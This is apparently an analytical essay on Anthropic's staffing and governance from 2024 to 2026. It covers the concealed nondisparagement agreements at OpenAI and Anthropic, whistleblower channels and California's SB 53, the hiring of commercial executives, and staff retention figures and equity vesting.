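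Concentrating safety researchers at Anthropic has benefits. Safety researchers at a frontier company can study a model before its release and perhaps change its design, which was the main reason Carlini gave for choosing Anthropic. They also have more colleagues who understand their problems. Schulman and Carlsmith both mentioned this as an attraction, so each hire probably makes the next one easier. Outsiders also benefit if Anthropic publishes what its researchers find. The field may well see more of Carlini's work than if he had stayed at DeepMind, which, Nolan notes, put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers.

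But nonprofits and grantmakers lose out too. Carlini had seriously considered starting a security nonprofit, with several potential funders interested and much of the planning done, but joined Anthropic instead. Carlsmith left a grantmaker that used its research to help decide which risks to fund work on. Independent groups like these can criticise every lab, but they can't easily match a frontier company's pay or access to models.

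The people who remain at other labs also have fewer allies. Kokotajlo said that those at OpenAI who were mainly concerned with the safety of general AI were "increasingly marginalized". He warned the staff still there about groupthink, because the majority's opinions and incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. If the race to the top works, OpenAI should respond to the departures by treating safety researchers better to keep them. Its generous salary for a head of preparedness fits that prediction, but a single appointment is weak evidence, and Altman's remark about his vibes hardly suggests that the departures changed his mind.

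Kokotajlo's warning could apply to Anthropic too. Carlsmith had heard complaints that its staff were overconfident about how far the company would put safety ahead of commercial incentives, but he could not judge them from outside. He also thought that gathering so many safety researchers there might make people less willing to criticise Anthropic and leave the field too exposed if the company failed. He had no rebuttal to this objection and said he was mostly "biting the bullet". He advised others to think hard about whether they would be more useful at a nonprofit, in government or at another AI company.

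## 2024: what departing employees may say about the company

Companies often ask departing employees to sign an agreement. A former employee bound only by confidentiality can call the company reckless, though she may not be able to describe the meeting that convinced her. If she has also signed a nondisparagement clause, she can't safely criticise the company, even using only public facts.

### OpenAI's exit agreement

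On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

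The threat to the shares made it very expensive to refuse, and the secrecy kept outsiders from learning that a former employee was silent because of a contract. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI had used such agreements since at least 2017, and people who signed accepted unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to its finances or reputation. OpenAI then retracted the terms, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. One commentator guessed that this exception mainly covered people who left to found Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's founders may not be entirely free to criticise OpenAI either.

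### The exchange on LessWrong

In mid-2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign similar concealed agreements. He was confident of this, he said, from private information he could not share. He said the company had offered at least one person a significant financial incentive to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to tell anyone about the promise. He did not know of any threat to vested equity. When a reader asked how many people had received such an offer, he declined to guess because the answer might expose his sources.

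Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, replied for the company in comments collected as *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*. He posted from a new, unverified user account, but Jack Clark, another founder, confirmed on Twitter that the reply was the company's official position. McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity. But he admitted that it had included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that the company would not enforce the terms against people who raised safety concerns.

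McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the clause. Habryka called this an apparent lie, because the agreements he knew of had explicitly forbidden people from mentioning it. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" it had never offered a confidential nondisparagement agreement. Habryka asked him to confirm plainly that it had, but McCandlish's comment page shows no further reply.

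#### Neel Nanda's agreement

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had signed a concealed nondisparagement agreement when he left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months. He received a cash payment and had no equity for the company to threaten. He said the secrecy clause was too explicit for him to have misread, though he would not have been very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about it.

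Nanda later published the main wording. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, and Anthropic's side included its directors, officers and employees. Both also agreed to keep the agreement's terms and existence confidential. The nondisparagement clause had exceptions for disclosures protected by British employment law, and for reporting crimes or regulatory breaches to the authorities. These exceptions would have let him take evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator, but not publish an essay arguing that the company was making AI more dangerous.

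Anthropic treated Nanda better than OpenAI treated its departing employees. It paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes for him, and offered to pay for one he chose himself instead. He did not ask Anthropic to remove the concealed clause. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered turning down the payment.

After the thread began, Nanda asked Anthropic to release him, and it freed him from both clauses. He then said he was broadly a fan of the company and would seriously consider going back. His main criticism was that it might push AI capabilities forward and make the race worse without explaining its position clearly. This fairly mild criticism suggests that the agreement had not been hiding a scandal in his case, though readers could learn that only after his release.

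#### How many people signed

Anthropic gave no number, and Nanda is the only person in the thread who confirmed under his own name that he had been bound. Ivan Vendrov, who left in 2023, wrote that he was under no such agreement. Another commenter pointed out that this was also true of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, so Vendrov clarified that Anthropic had never offered him one. Vendrov's memoir mentions confidentiality agreements, which shows that a person can be bound to confidentiality without being under the other kind of agreement.

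A current employee reported finding no such terms in their own contract. That is weak evidence, because OpenAI's staff did not usually see its nondisparagement terms until they left. Employees also tend to see severance agreements only when they leave. Companies normally offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who resigns may never receive an agreement. If Anthropic followed this practice, only a minority of departing employees would have received its default terms. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had also offered severance to people who left voluntarily, and McCandlish did not answer. Nanda does not say whether he resigned.

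Some readers thought the criticism of Anthropic was excessive. One startup founder had received severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm, and both contained nondisparagement and confidentiality clauses. He argued that companies use these clauses because dismissals can become bitter and a company often can't answer an unfair complaint without legal risk. Someone who refuses to sign usually loses a few weeks' or months' pay, whereas OpenAI had threatened shares that people had already earned.

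That is a good reason to judge Anthropic less harshly than OpenAI, but it doesn't justify hiding the clause. Another commenter noted that a company could pay a dismissed employee not to complain about the dismissal while leaving her free to disclose the deal and criticise the company on other subjects years later. Anthropic was also slow to tell the public that it was changing its agreements. It says it began doing so about two weeks after Piper's report, but it announced this only after Habryka's allegation.

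### What the company now promises

Nanda had asked whether Anthropic would still enforce old agreements against criticism unrelated to safety. He got a complete release for himself, but McCandlish gave no general answer and told others with concerns to email human resources.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises not to impose nondisparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Any nondisparagement clause the company does offer must allow people to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Anthropic may therefore still pay someone not to criticise its management or business practices. The promise also does not mention contractors, and Nanda's agreement called him "the Consultant".

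Ending the secrecy is probably the more useful change. When former employees can say what they signed, readers can ask them and consider the answer when judging what they say about the company. But this protection depends largely on Anthropic keeping its own rules, which its board can change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### The internal reporting channel

Anthropic already had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024. An employee explained on LessWrong that current and former staff could submit reports and documents through an outside company's website, even from a private device. The site issued a random password for follow-up messages. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who was then McCandlish. Anyone who did not trust him could go to the board, where Daniela Amodei handled such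 reports.

Readers objected that someone worried about Dario Amodei's conduct might not want to report it to his sister. The employee thought the arrangement would be fine in practice but agreed to suggest adding another director.

Anthropic published its policy on these reports in December 2025. By then Jared Kaplan was the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about him went to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under the July 2026 rules, a report about the officer must go to at least one board member. The rules also require prompt investigation, protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board. At least 200 employees must receive unredacted versions of the company's reports on the risks of its models, so they can check whether the public versions are misleading.

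The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which had been campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called Anthropic's publication a meaningful step in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). It noted that the document covered only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that other misconduct came under unpublished policies. Anthropic was the second major AI company to publish, after OpenAI in October 2024, and AIWI credited it with being the first to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, since the dispute over concealed agreements was only a year and a half old and a California law requiring an internal channel was about to take effect.

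Publishing a policy also doesn't show that the channel is safe to use. AIWI reported that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the US Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally, though this is probably largely because most whistleblowers start internally anyway. Anthropic could help show whether its channel is safe by regularly publishing how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous and what happens to them. It promised to monitor the system, and AIWI was waiting to see whether it would publish the results.

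OpenAI (2026) released a revised whistleblower policy in January. Drew wrote in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the change might push other AI companies to follow. This is the kind of competition one would expect from the race to the top, although OpenAI had published first.

### Protection under California law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Its requirements applied from 1 January 2026 (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*). The law covers companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic is far above the revenue threshold and very probably above the computing one.

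The California Legislature gave special protection to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not use a contract to stop them from reporting a catastrophic risk, or punish them for reporting one, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

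Protected reports can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has authority to investigate, but not to journalists or the public. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

Other employees have narrower protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report a suspected violation of the law to the authorities, including a materially misleading company statement about catastrophic risk. If a catastrophic risk involves no violation, SB 53 protects only "covered employees" who report it, and it is unclear who counts as covered. Depending on how broadly the term is read, it might include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team.

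Contractors have no protection under the law, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangers. An early version of the bill had included them, but the California State Assembly listed their removal among the later changes. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, one critic complained that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protection down to certain people and certain threats. Anthropic had openly supported SB 53. It had also eventually backed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a broader definition of employees, but criticised that bill's whistleblower provisions, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

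The death threshold may also discourage people from reporting risks. LawAI observed that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, whereas New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. Nobody can calculate the consequences of a new AI system that precisely. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for Anthropic, so fear of a lawsuit is the stronger deterrent.

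Large companies must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause to believe it, which is a higher standard. LawAI pointed out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under that section if the company punished her.

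### What people said in 2026

Former employees criticised Anthropic openly in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, publicly warned when he left that the world was in peril. In September Jacob Coxon, who also accused the company of recklessness, said that executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but expressed fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. A strict nondisparagement clause would have forbidden much of this criticism. SB 53 would probably not have protected Coxon's statements, because he was addressing the public and not reporting a specific danger to the authorities.

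Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and added that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

These statements contain strong opinions but few internal facts. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. So he may have had no specific failure to reveal. Vendrov, by contrast, chose the material for his memoir partly to respect his confidentiality agreements.

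Anthropic's promise about nondisparagement does little to protect someone in his position, because it does not allow former employees to publish confidential information. The public also will not see most of what covered employees tell the state, because SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law. The attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year, starting in January 2027.

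## 2024 to 2026: executives hired for product, sales and finance

In May 2024, the month Jan Leike arrived to continue his superalignment work, Anthropic announced two executives, one from consumer technology and one from corporate finance. Mike Krieger became chief product officer, in charge of product engineering, management and design. He had co-founded Instagram and, as its chief technology officer, built an engineering team of more than 450 people. He then spent three years on Artifact, a news app that Yahoo bought in April 2024. Anthropic wanted him to expand its business applications and bring Claude to a wider audience (Anthropic, 2024).

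Anthropic announced Krishna Rao as chief financial officer on 21 May, although he had held the post since April, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. He came from the same job at Fanatics Commerce, a sports merchandise business. Before that, he had helped Airbnb raise more than $10 billion, partly through its stock market listing. Anthropic's revenue was running at only $87 million a year at the start of 2024, so hiring someone with that experience suggests its leaders already expected to need a lot of outside money.

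### Sales and engineering, 2025

In July 2025, Anthropic announced that Paul Smith would become its first chief commercial officer later that year. Smith had run global customer and field operations at ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, and had worked at Salesforce and Microsoft. *Anthropic follows enterprise software industry playbook, hires Smith as commercial chief*, from the analyst firm Constellation Research, presents his appointment and the launch of a Claude product for financial services as signs that Anthropic wanted to become an enterprise software company.

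In September Chris Ciauri joined Smith's leadership group as managing director of international, responsible for the overseas offices. He had most recently been chief executive of Unily, a workplace software company. Earlier he spent a decade at Salesforce, where he helped raise annual revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from under $200 million to more than $3 billion.

The same month, Vitaly Gudanets joined from Netflix as chief information security officer, the post he had held there. His work matters for safety as well as for customers, because a spy who stole a model could run it without Anthropic's safeguards.

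Rahul Patil's appointment as chief technology officer in October changed more inside the company. He had held the same title at Stripe, the payments company, and he replaced Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. Patil took charge of engineering for products, computing, infrastructure, data science, security and inference (running finished models for customers). McCandlish became chief architect. He kept control of pre-training and took on research productivity and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results. Exame's *Novo CTO assume Anthropic para acelerar escalabilidade de IA* (2025) reported that the reorganisation also brought the product engineers closer to the infrastructure teams.

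Anthropic filled some new posts from within. In November it promoted Sasha de Marigny to be its first chief communications officer, as Axios reported.

### Changes during 2026

Krieger left the top product job in January 2026 to join Labs, a team that develops experimental products. He leads it with Ben Mann, an early employee who worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Labs had existed since mid-2024, and Anthropic planned to double the team's staff within six months, according to Storyboard18's *Instagram co-founder Mike Krieger moves to lead Anthropic’s AI incubator* (2026). An earlier experiment, the coding agent Claude Code, had gone from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months, Anthropic wrote in *Introducing Labs*.

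Ami Vora took over the main product organisation, which turns successful experiments into products that many customers can rely on. She had joined only in December 2025, after 15 years at Meta, where she held senior product jobs at Facebook and WhatsApp.

Several of the year's other hires work on computing capacity. Haranas (2026), in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, lists Eric Boyd, head of infrastructure, and Tim Hughes, a data-centre developer who now finds land and electricity for Anthropic. Boyd came from Microsoft, where he spent 17 years and managed the cloud infrastructure that served both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

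In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for policy and relations with governments. He had led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July and was a former justice of the California Supreme Court. A study he co-led in 2025 informed SB 53, the state's AI law. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*, his tasks include finding common ground with the Trump administration. Besides the Pentagon dispute, the administration had temporarily stopped Anthropic from selling its two strongest models to foreigners.

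Cuéllar had also been a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust since January, so he went from helping to oversee Anthropic's leaders to being one of them. There is no sign that he had been lenient towards the company. But a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to avoid antagonising its leaders, even if he is barred from holding its stock.

Anthropic appointed a new general counsel in August too. *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* (Perez, 2026) reported that the previous one moved to a job coordinating with foreign governments.

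The company also lost product staff. Cat Wu, who ran product for Claude Code and for Cowork, the office-work agent, left on 30 October and within days joined OpenAI, where she now manages core products. Two other prominent members of the Claude Code team, Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, had announced their departures on 24 October, according to Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026). Wu gave no reason for leaving, but she said she respected OpenAI partly because it treated good products as part of its mission. Leike had left OpenAI complaining that products came before safety there. Wu's move shows that the two companies compete for the same commercial talent, though one departure can't show what Anthropic's product managers as a group believe.

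### What the founders kept

Most of these executives whose manager is publicly known report to Daniela Amodei. She manages Patil, de Marigny, Cuéllar and, since his move to Labs, Krieger. Gudanets probably reports to Patil, who runs security engineering. Anthropic did not say who Rao and Smith would report to when it announced their hiring, but it quoted Daniela Amodei welcoming both.

Observer notes that Amodei was a risk manager at Stripe before she ran safety and policy at OpenAI. McCandlish also reports to her, so she is responsible for both customer products and the training of new models. If Patil wanted engineers for a product and McCandlish wanted them for research, Amodei would presumably have to decide who got them.

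The founders still lead most of the research. Jared Kaplan directs the science and oversees Leike's alignment group, and Chris Olah leads interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The role of Responsible Scaling Officer also stayed with a founder when Kaplan took over from McCandlish. Leadership of computing is less clear. Tom Brown is chief compute officer, but Patil's responsibilities also include computing, and Boyd now runs infrastructure.

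Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, was still head of policy in April 2026, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). He now heads the company's public benefit work, and Cuéllar, who is not a founder, leads policy.

The table gives a rough count of where senior managers came from, based on Observer's two lists of leading executives. The second list omits Smith and Ciauri, so the last row adds them.

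| List | Founders | Hired from the safety community | Hired from technology and other ordinary firms | Early employee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer, November 2025 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Observer, April 2026 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| April 2026 with Smith and Ciauri | 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

The early employee is Mann, whom Observer calls a co-founder even though it puts the number of founders at seven. Leike is the only person on any of the lists whom Anthropic recruited from the safety community, but several founders had worked on safety at OpenAI. Most of the leaders' safety expertise therefore belongs to the founders, and Anthropic would have to replace it if they left.

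The founders hold a smaller share of posts further down the hierarchy. In May 2026 The Information published an organisation chart of 64 powerful people at Anthropic, including directors and trustees. The seven founders make up at most 11% of that group. They are also a minority on the board, where Dario and Daniela Amodei sit with five directors from business and investment. Two of the five joined in 2026: Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who had also worked in the White House, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic can therefore look like a founders' company or an ordinary corporation, depending on which posts are counted. The founders' voting control is better evidence of who would win a serious disagreement.

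### Effects on safety work

The case for hiring commercial managers is that they free researchers from work that others can do better and bring in the money that safety research needs. The clearest example of a researcher freed this way is McCandlish, who changed jobs and could concentrate on training large models once Patil was running engineering. But pre-training makes models more capable, so the change helped safety only if Anthropic is right that good safety research requires the strongest models.

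Under these managers, revenue grew almost twelvefold from 2024 to 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. By September 2026 more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. It is hard to say how much of this growth the managers caused, since Claude Code began as a small internal tool and might have sold well under almost anyone. Anthropic still had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but its sales made it much easier to raise the difference from investors. The revenue figures don't show whether safety researchers got a larger share of the money.

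Critics can reply that managers focus most on the results they are responsible for, which for Smith and Vora are sales and products. Div Garg, who runs another AI company, told Observer that Anthropic's constraint was no longer model quality but "turning capability into things people actually use and pay for". Garg was judging from outside, but if executives share his view, product launches will tend to get engineers and computing power ahead of research when there isn't enough for both.

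Large customers add to the pressure, since five of them accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If one threatened to leave over a delayed model or a strict safeguard, the sales team would have a strong argument for giving way. Rao also had a personal interest in the share listing, because in February 2026 he received about 1.86 million stock units that depended partly on the listing's registration taking effect. But other employees owned shares too, so this incentive was not limited to commercial staff.

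Smith answers that safety and sales support each other. When Anthropic announced Ciauri's appointment, Smith called safety and trust "the foundation enterprises need when AI powers their business". He is right about some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that keeps its data private and follows instructions reliably, but it has much less reason to pay Anthropic to hold back a stronger model or to study how a future system might escape human control. Commercial managers are most likely to support the safety work that customers notice, so the work on existential risk depends more on the founders.

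Ivan Vendrov complained about commercial work well before Krieger arrived, which weakens the claim that these managers turned a research group towards business. A more plausible criticism is that they have made the founders' commercial strategy harder to reverse, since thousands of customers now depend on Claude and whole departments exist to serve them.

The limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is one of Anthropic's best-known acts of restraint, and it came after Krieger, Rao, Smith, Patil and Vora had all joined. Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences against hackers. Observer credited Labs with the decision and reported that Mann and Krieger, a former Instagram executive, oversaw the release. Observer may have overstated the team's part, since Anthropic describes Labs as a place for developing products. The restraint also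 had commercial benefits. Microsoft and Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic a few months earlier, were among the organisations that received access. Even so, the episode is evidence against the idea that commercial managers had taken control of release decisions.

Anthropic's presentation to investors is less reassuring. After a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company was understating its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may therefore be more committed to safety than it sounds. But shareholders who bought relying on the milder description may object when the company makes an expensive sacrifice, and Rao and his colleagues will have to answer them.

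None of the company announcements, executive profiles or news reports about these appointments describes a specific decision on which a commercial executive and safety staff disagreed. That is weak evidence of agreement, because companies rarely announce internal disputes. But Jacob Coxon, who had more reason than most to mention such a dispute when he resigned, said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

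## 2025: staff retention during the competition for AI researchers

In the summer of 2025 Meta was hiring researchers for a new unit called Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, often made the offers himself. Fortune (2025) reported that several sources had confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly packages at least that large. The biggest reported offer was $1.5 billion over at least six years, to a researcher named Tulloch at Thinking Machines, the start-up John Schulman had joined after leaving Anthropic. Tulloch turned the offer down that summer, and Meta disputed the figure.

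By mid-August, Meta had hired at least seven people from rival AI companies, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic lost at least two engineers to Meta, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Both had previously worked at Meta for several years, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*.

### Amodei's refusal to match offers

Dario Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July that he had told the whole company on Slack that Anthropic would not respond to Meta's offers person by person (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He said Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level, and "we don't negotiate that level because we think it's unfair". He argued that if Zuckerberg threw a dart at a board and hit someone's name, that person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

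Amodei thought Meta could hurt Anthropic only if Anthropic panicked and destroyed its own culture by treating employees unfairly to keep them. He called the episode "a unifying moment for the company" and said Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", meaning belief in the mission.

The policy also limited Anthropic's spending. Matching ten offers of $100 million would have cost $1 billion, at a time when Amodei put the company's revenue at around $4.5 billion a year. Sam Altman and Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, also said they would not match such offers, so the refusal does not distinguish a company devoted to safety from other employers that want to avoid a bidding war.

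Amodei said that far fewer people had left for Meta from Anthropic than from other companies, and that he had talked to "plenty of people" who turned Meta down, some of whom would not even speak to Zuckerberg. He did not say how many had received offers or how large the offers were. Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so it would probably have lost fewer people anyway. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports a similar boast from Altman, that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers.

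### SignalFire's retention figures

The best-known figures on Anthropic's retention come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers to help the companies it invests in. SignalFire (2025) found that Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires two years after they joined, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. TechRepublic reported that the Anthropic employees in this group were hired between 2021 and early 2023. Fortune (2025) described them as hired "over the last two years", but many people hired in that period would not yet have completed two years.

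SignalFire published the report on 20 May 2025, before Meta's summer recruiting drive, so the 80% figure cannot show that Anthropic's staff resisted Meta's offers. Later articles often mention the two together.

Anthropic's group was also small. The company had 160 employees in July 2023, so perhaps 150 people had joined by early that year. In a group that size, the two-point lead over DeepMind amounts to three people. The gap with OpenAI amounts to about twenty, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

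In August 2025 SignalFire released a second measure, the number of engineers each company hired for every one it lost. The table shows it beside the two-year figures. The middle column converts those figures into a yearly rate, assuming people left at a steady pace.

| Company | Still there after two years | Implied yearly loss | Engineers hired per engineer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% | 2.68 |
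| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% | 1.17 (all of Google) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% | 2.18 |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% | 2.07 |

The last column mostly measures growth. A company with 1,000 engineers that loses 200 and hires 536 scores 2.68, while one of the same size that loses 50 and hires 60 scores 1.2, even though it is much better at keeping people. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) used the same data to praise Meta, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI were too small and new for anyone to assess their retention properly.

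SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. These ratios depend partly on company size, because a larger employer has more people to lose. If one company has five times as many engineers as another, and engineers at both are equally likely to switch, five will move to the smaller company for every one who moves to the larger. SignalFire acknowledged part of this, saying some of the movement was expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

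#### What LinkedIn profiles can miss

SignalFire took its retention data from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves, and warned that they may contain mistakes or incomplete dates. People who leave a company without updating their profiles still count as employees. When TechRepublic checked, neither Pobar nor Bakhtin had updated his profiles to show the move to Meta. Researchers who worry about spies may not list their employer at all. SignalFire gave no separate figure for Meta's AI division because LinkedIn does not list it separately, so the 64% covers all of Meta, including advertising sales staff.

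Profiles can also miss short absences. In July 2025 Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, who led Claude Code, left for Anysphere, the maker of the rival coding tool Cursor, and came back within weeks. A database that records jobs by month could easily show no break. Their departure is evidence against both explanations of Anthropic's retention, since neither the mission nor their shares kept them from leaving.

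The figures also combine resignations with dismissals, and safety researchers with all other staff. If Anthropic had lost a third of its alignment staff and almost no engineers, its overall retention rate could still have been 80%.

### Why people stayed

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's retention to its culture, including flexible working arrangements and the freedom it gives researchers. Heather Doshay, a partner at the firm, told Mint that job seekers named Anthropic as their dream company more often than any other, and she thought its outspokenness about safety was a large part of the reason. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that such popularity was cyclical and that people wanted to work wherever the best model was. Engineers often like to work on a product they admire, so this could be true even if they aren't motivated by ideals or money.

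DeepMind kept 78% of its staff, almost the same proportion as Anthropic, though it belongs to Google and has no comparable founding story. This is evidence against the view that Anthropic's mission was decisive in retaining staff. Contracts that make researchers wait before joining a competitor may partly explain DeepMind's figure.

OpenAI's valuation, like Anthropic's, climbed steeply between 2023 and 2025, yet only 67% of OpenAI's recruits stayed at least two years. This suggests that a rising share price was not enough to retain staff. The fight over Altman's dismissal and the complaints of OpenAI's safety researchers probably contributed to the departures. The comparison is the best statistical evidence that something other than money helped Anthropic keep its staff, though OpenAI may simply have lacked stable leadership.

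### How shares tie employees to the company

Technology companies usually pay partly in stock options, which let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, or in restricted stock units, which turn into shares once she meets certain conditions. Both vest, meaning she earns them gradually by staying. Nothing vests until she has worked for a minimum period, called the cliff. If she leaves, she normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

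In 2026, Anthropic's employees had to stay six months before any of their equity vested, a threshold known as a cliff. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, which drew on an interview Coxon gave to Axios, reported that he left after four months. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he kept a financial interest in the industry. Anthropic's cliff must once have been longer, because Ivan Vendrov left in 2023 after seven or eight months without reaching it. The usual cliff at start-ups is a year. By shortening its cliff, Anthropic let disillusioned recruits leave sooner without losing all their equity.

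Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees can have wealth they are unable to spend. After its March 2025 funding round, Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former staff with at least two years' service, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Each could sell up to 20% of their holding, to a limit of $2 million, at the price investors had paid in March. The buyback was worth several hundred million dollars in total.

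The next sale was much larger. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* reported that the company was preparing a tender offer, an organised chance for staff to sell shares. Anthropic completed one in April. Sellers, including current and former employees, sold 179,883,540 shares at $25.9136 each, or about $4.66 billion in total, according to prospectus figures reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. By June, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

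These sales can help retention because employees who can turn some of their shares into cash no longer have to move to a company that pays higher salaries. But employees with a few million dollars in the bank can also afford to resign on principle. The 2025 buyback was open to former employees too, so nobody with two years' service had to stay at Anthropic to take part.

#### A worked example

Suppose an engineer joined Anthropic in March 2025 with shares worth $400,000, vesting in equal yearly instalments over four years, a common period in Silicon Valley. The table shows how the grant's value changes if the share price rises in line with the company's valuation. The 2025 valuations come from Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025), and the last one from The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

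| Date | Valuation of Anthropic | Whole grant | One yearly instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $1.19 million | $298,000 |
| November 2025 | $350 billion | $2.28 million | $569,000 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $6.28 million | $1.57 million |

By May 2026 she has earned her first instalment. If she resigns, she loses the other three, which were worth $300,000 when she joined and are now worth $4.7 million. To make up her loss, a rival would have to pay her almost $1.6 million a year on top of her salary. She may well stay even if she has come to think that Anthropic is reckless. A colleague with the same grant who believes deeply in the mission stays too, and both count equally towards the retention rate.

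The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic issued new shares as it raised money, which made each existing share a smaller part of the company. The price per share, which accounts for this dilution, rose from $25.91 in the April tender to $83 at the listing in November. The average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options was $2.89, so an unvested option at that price would have been worth about $23 in April and $80 in November.

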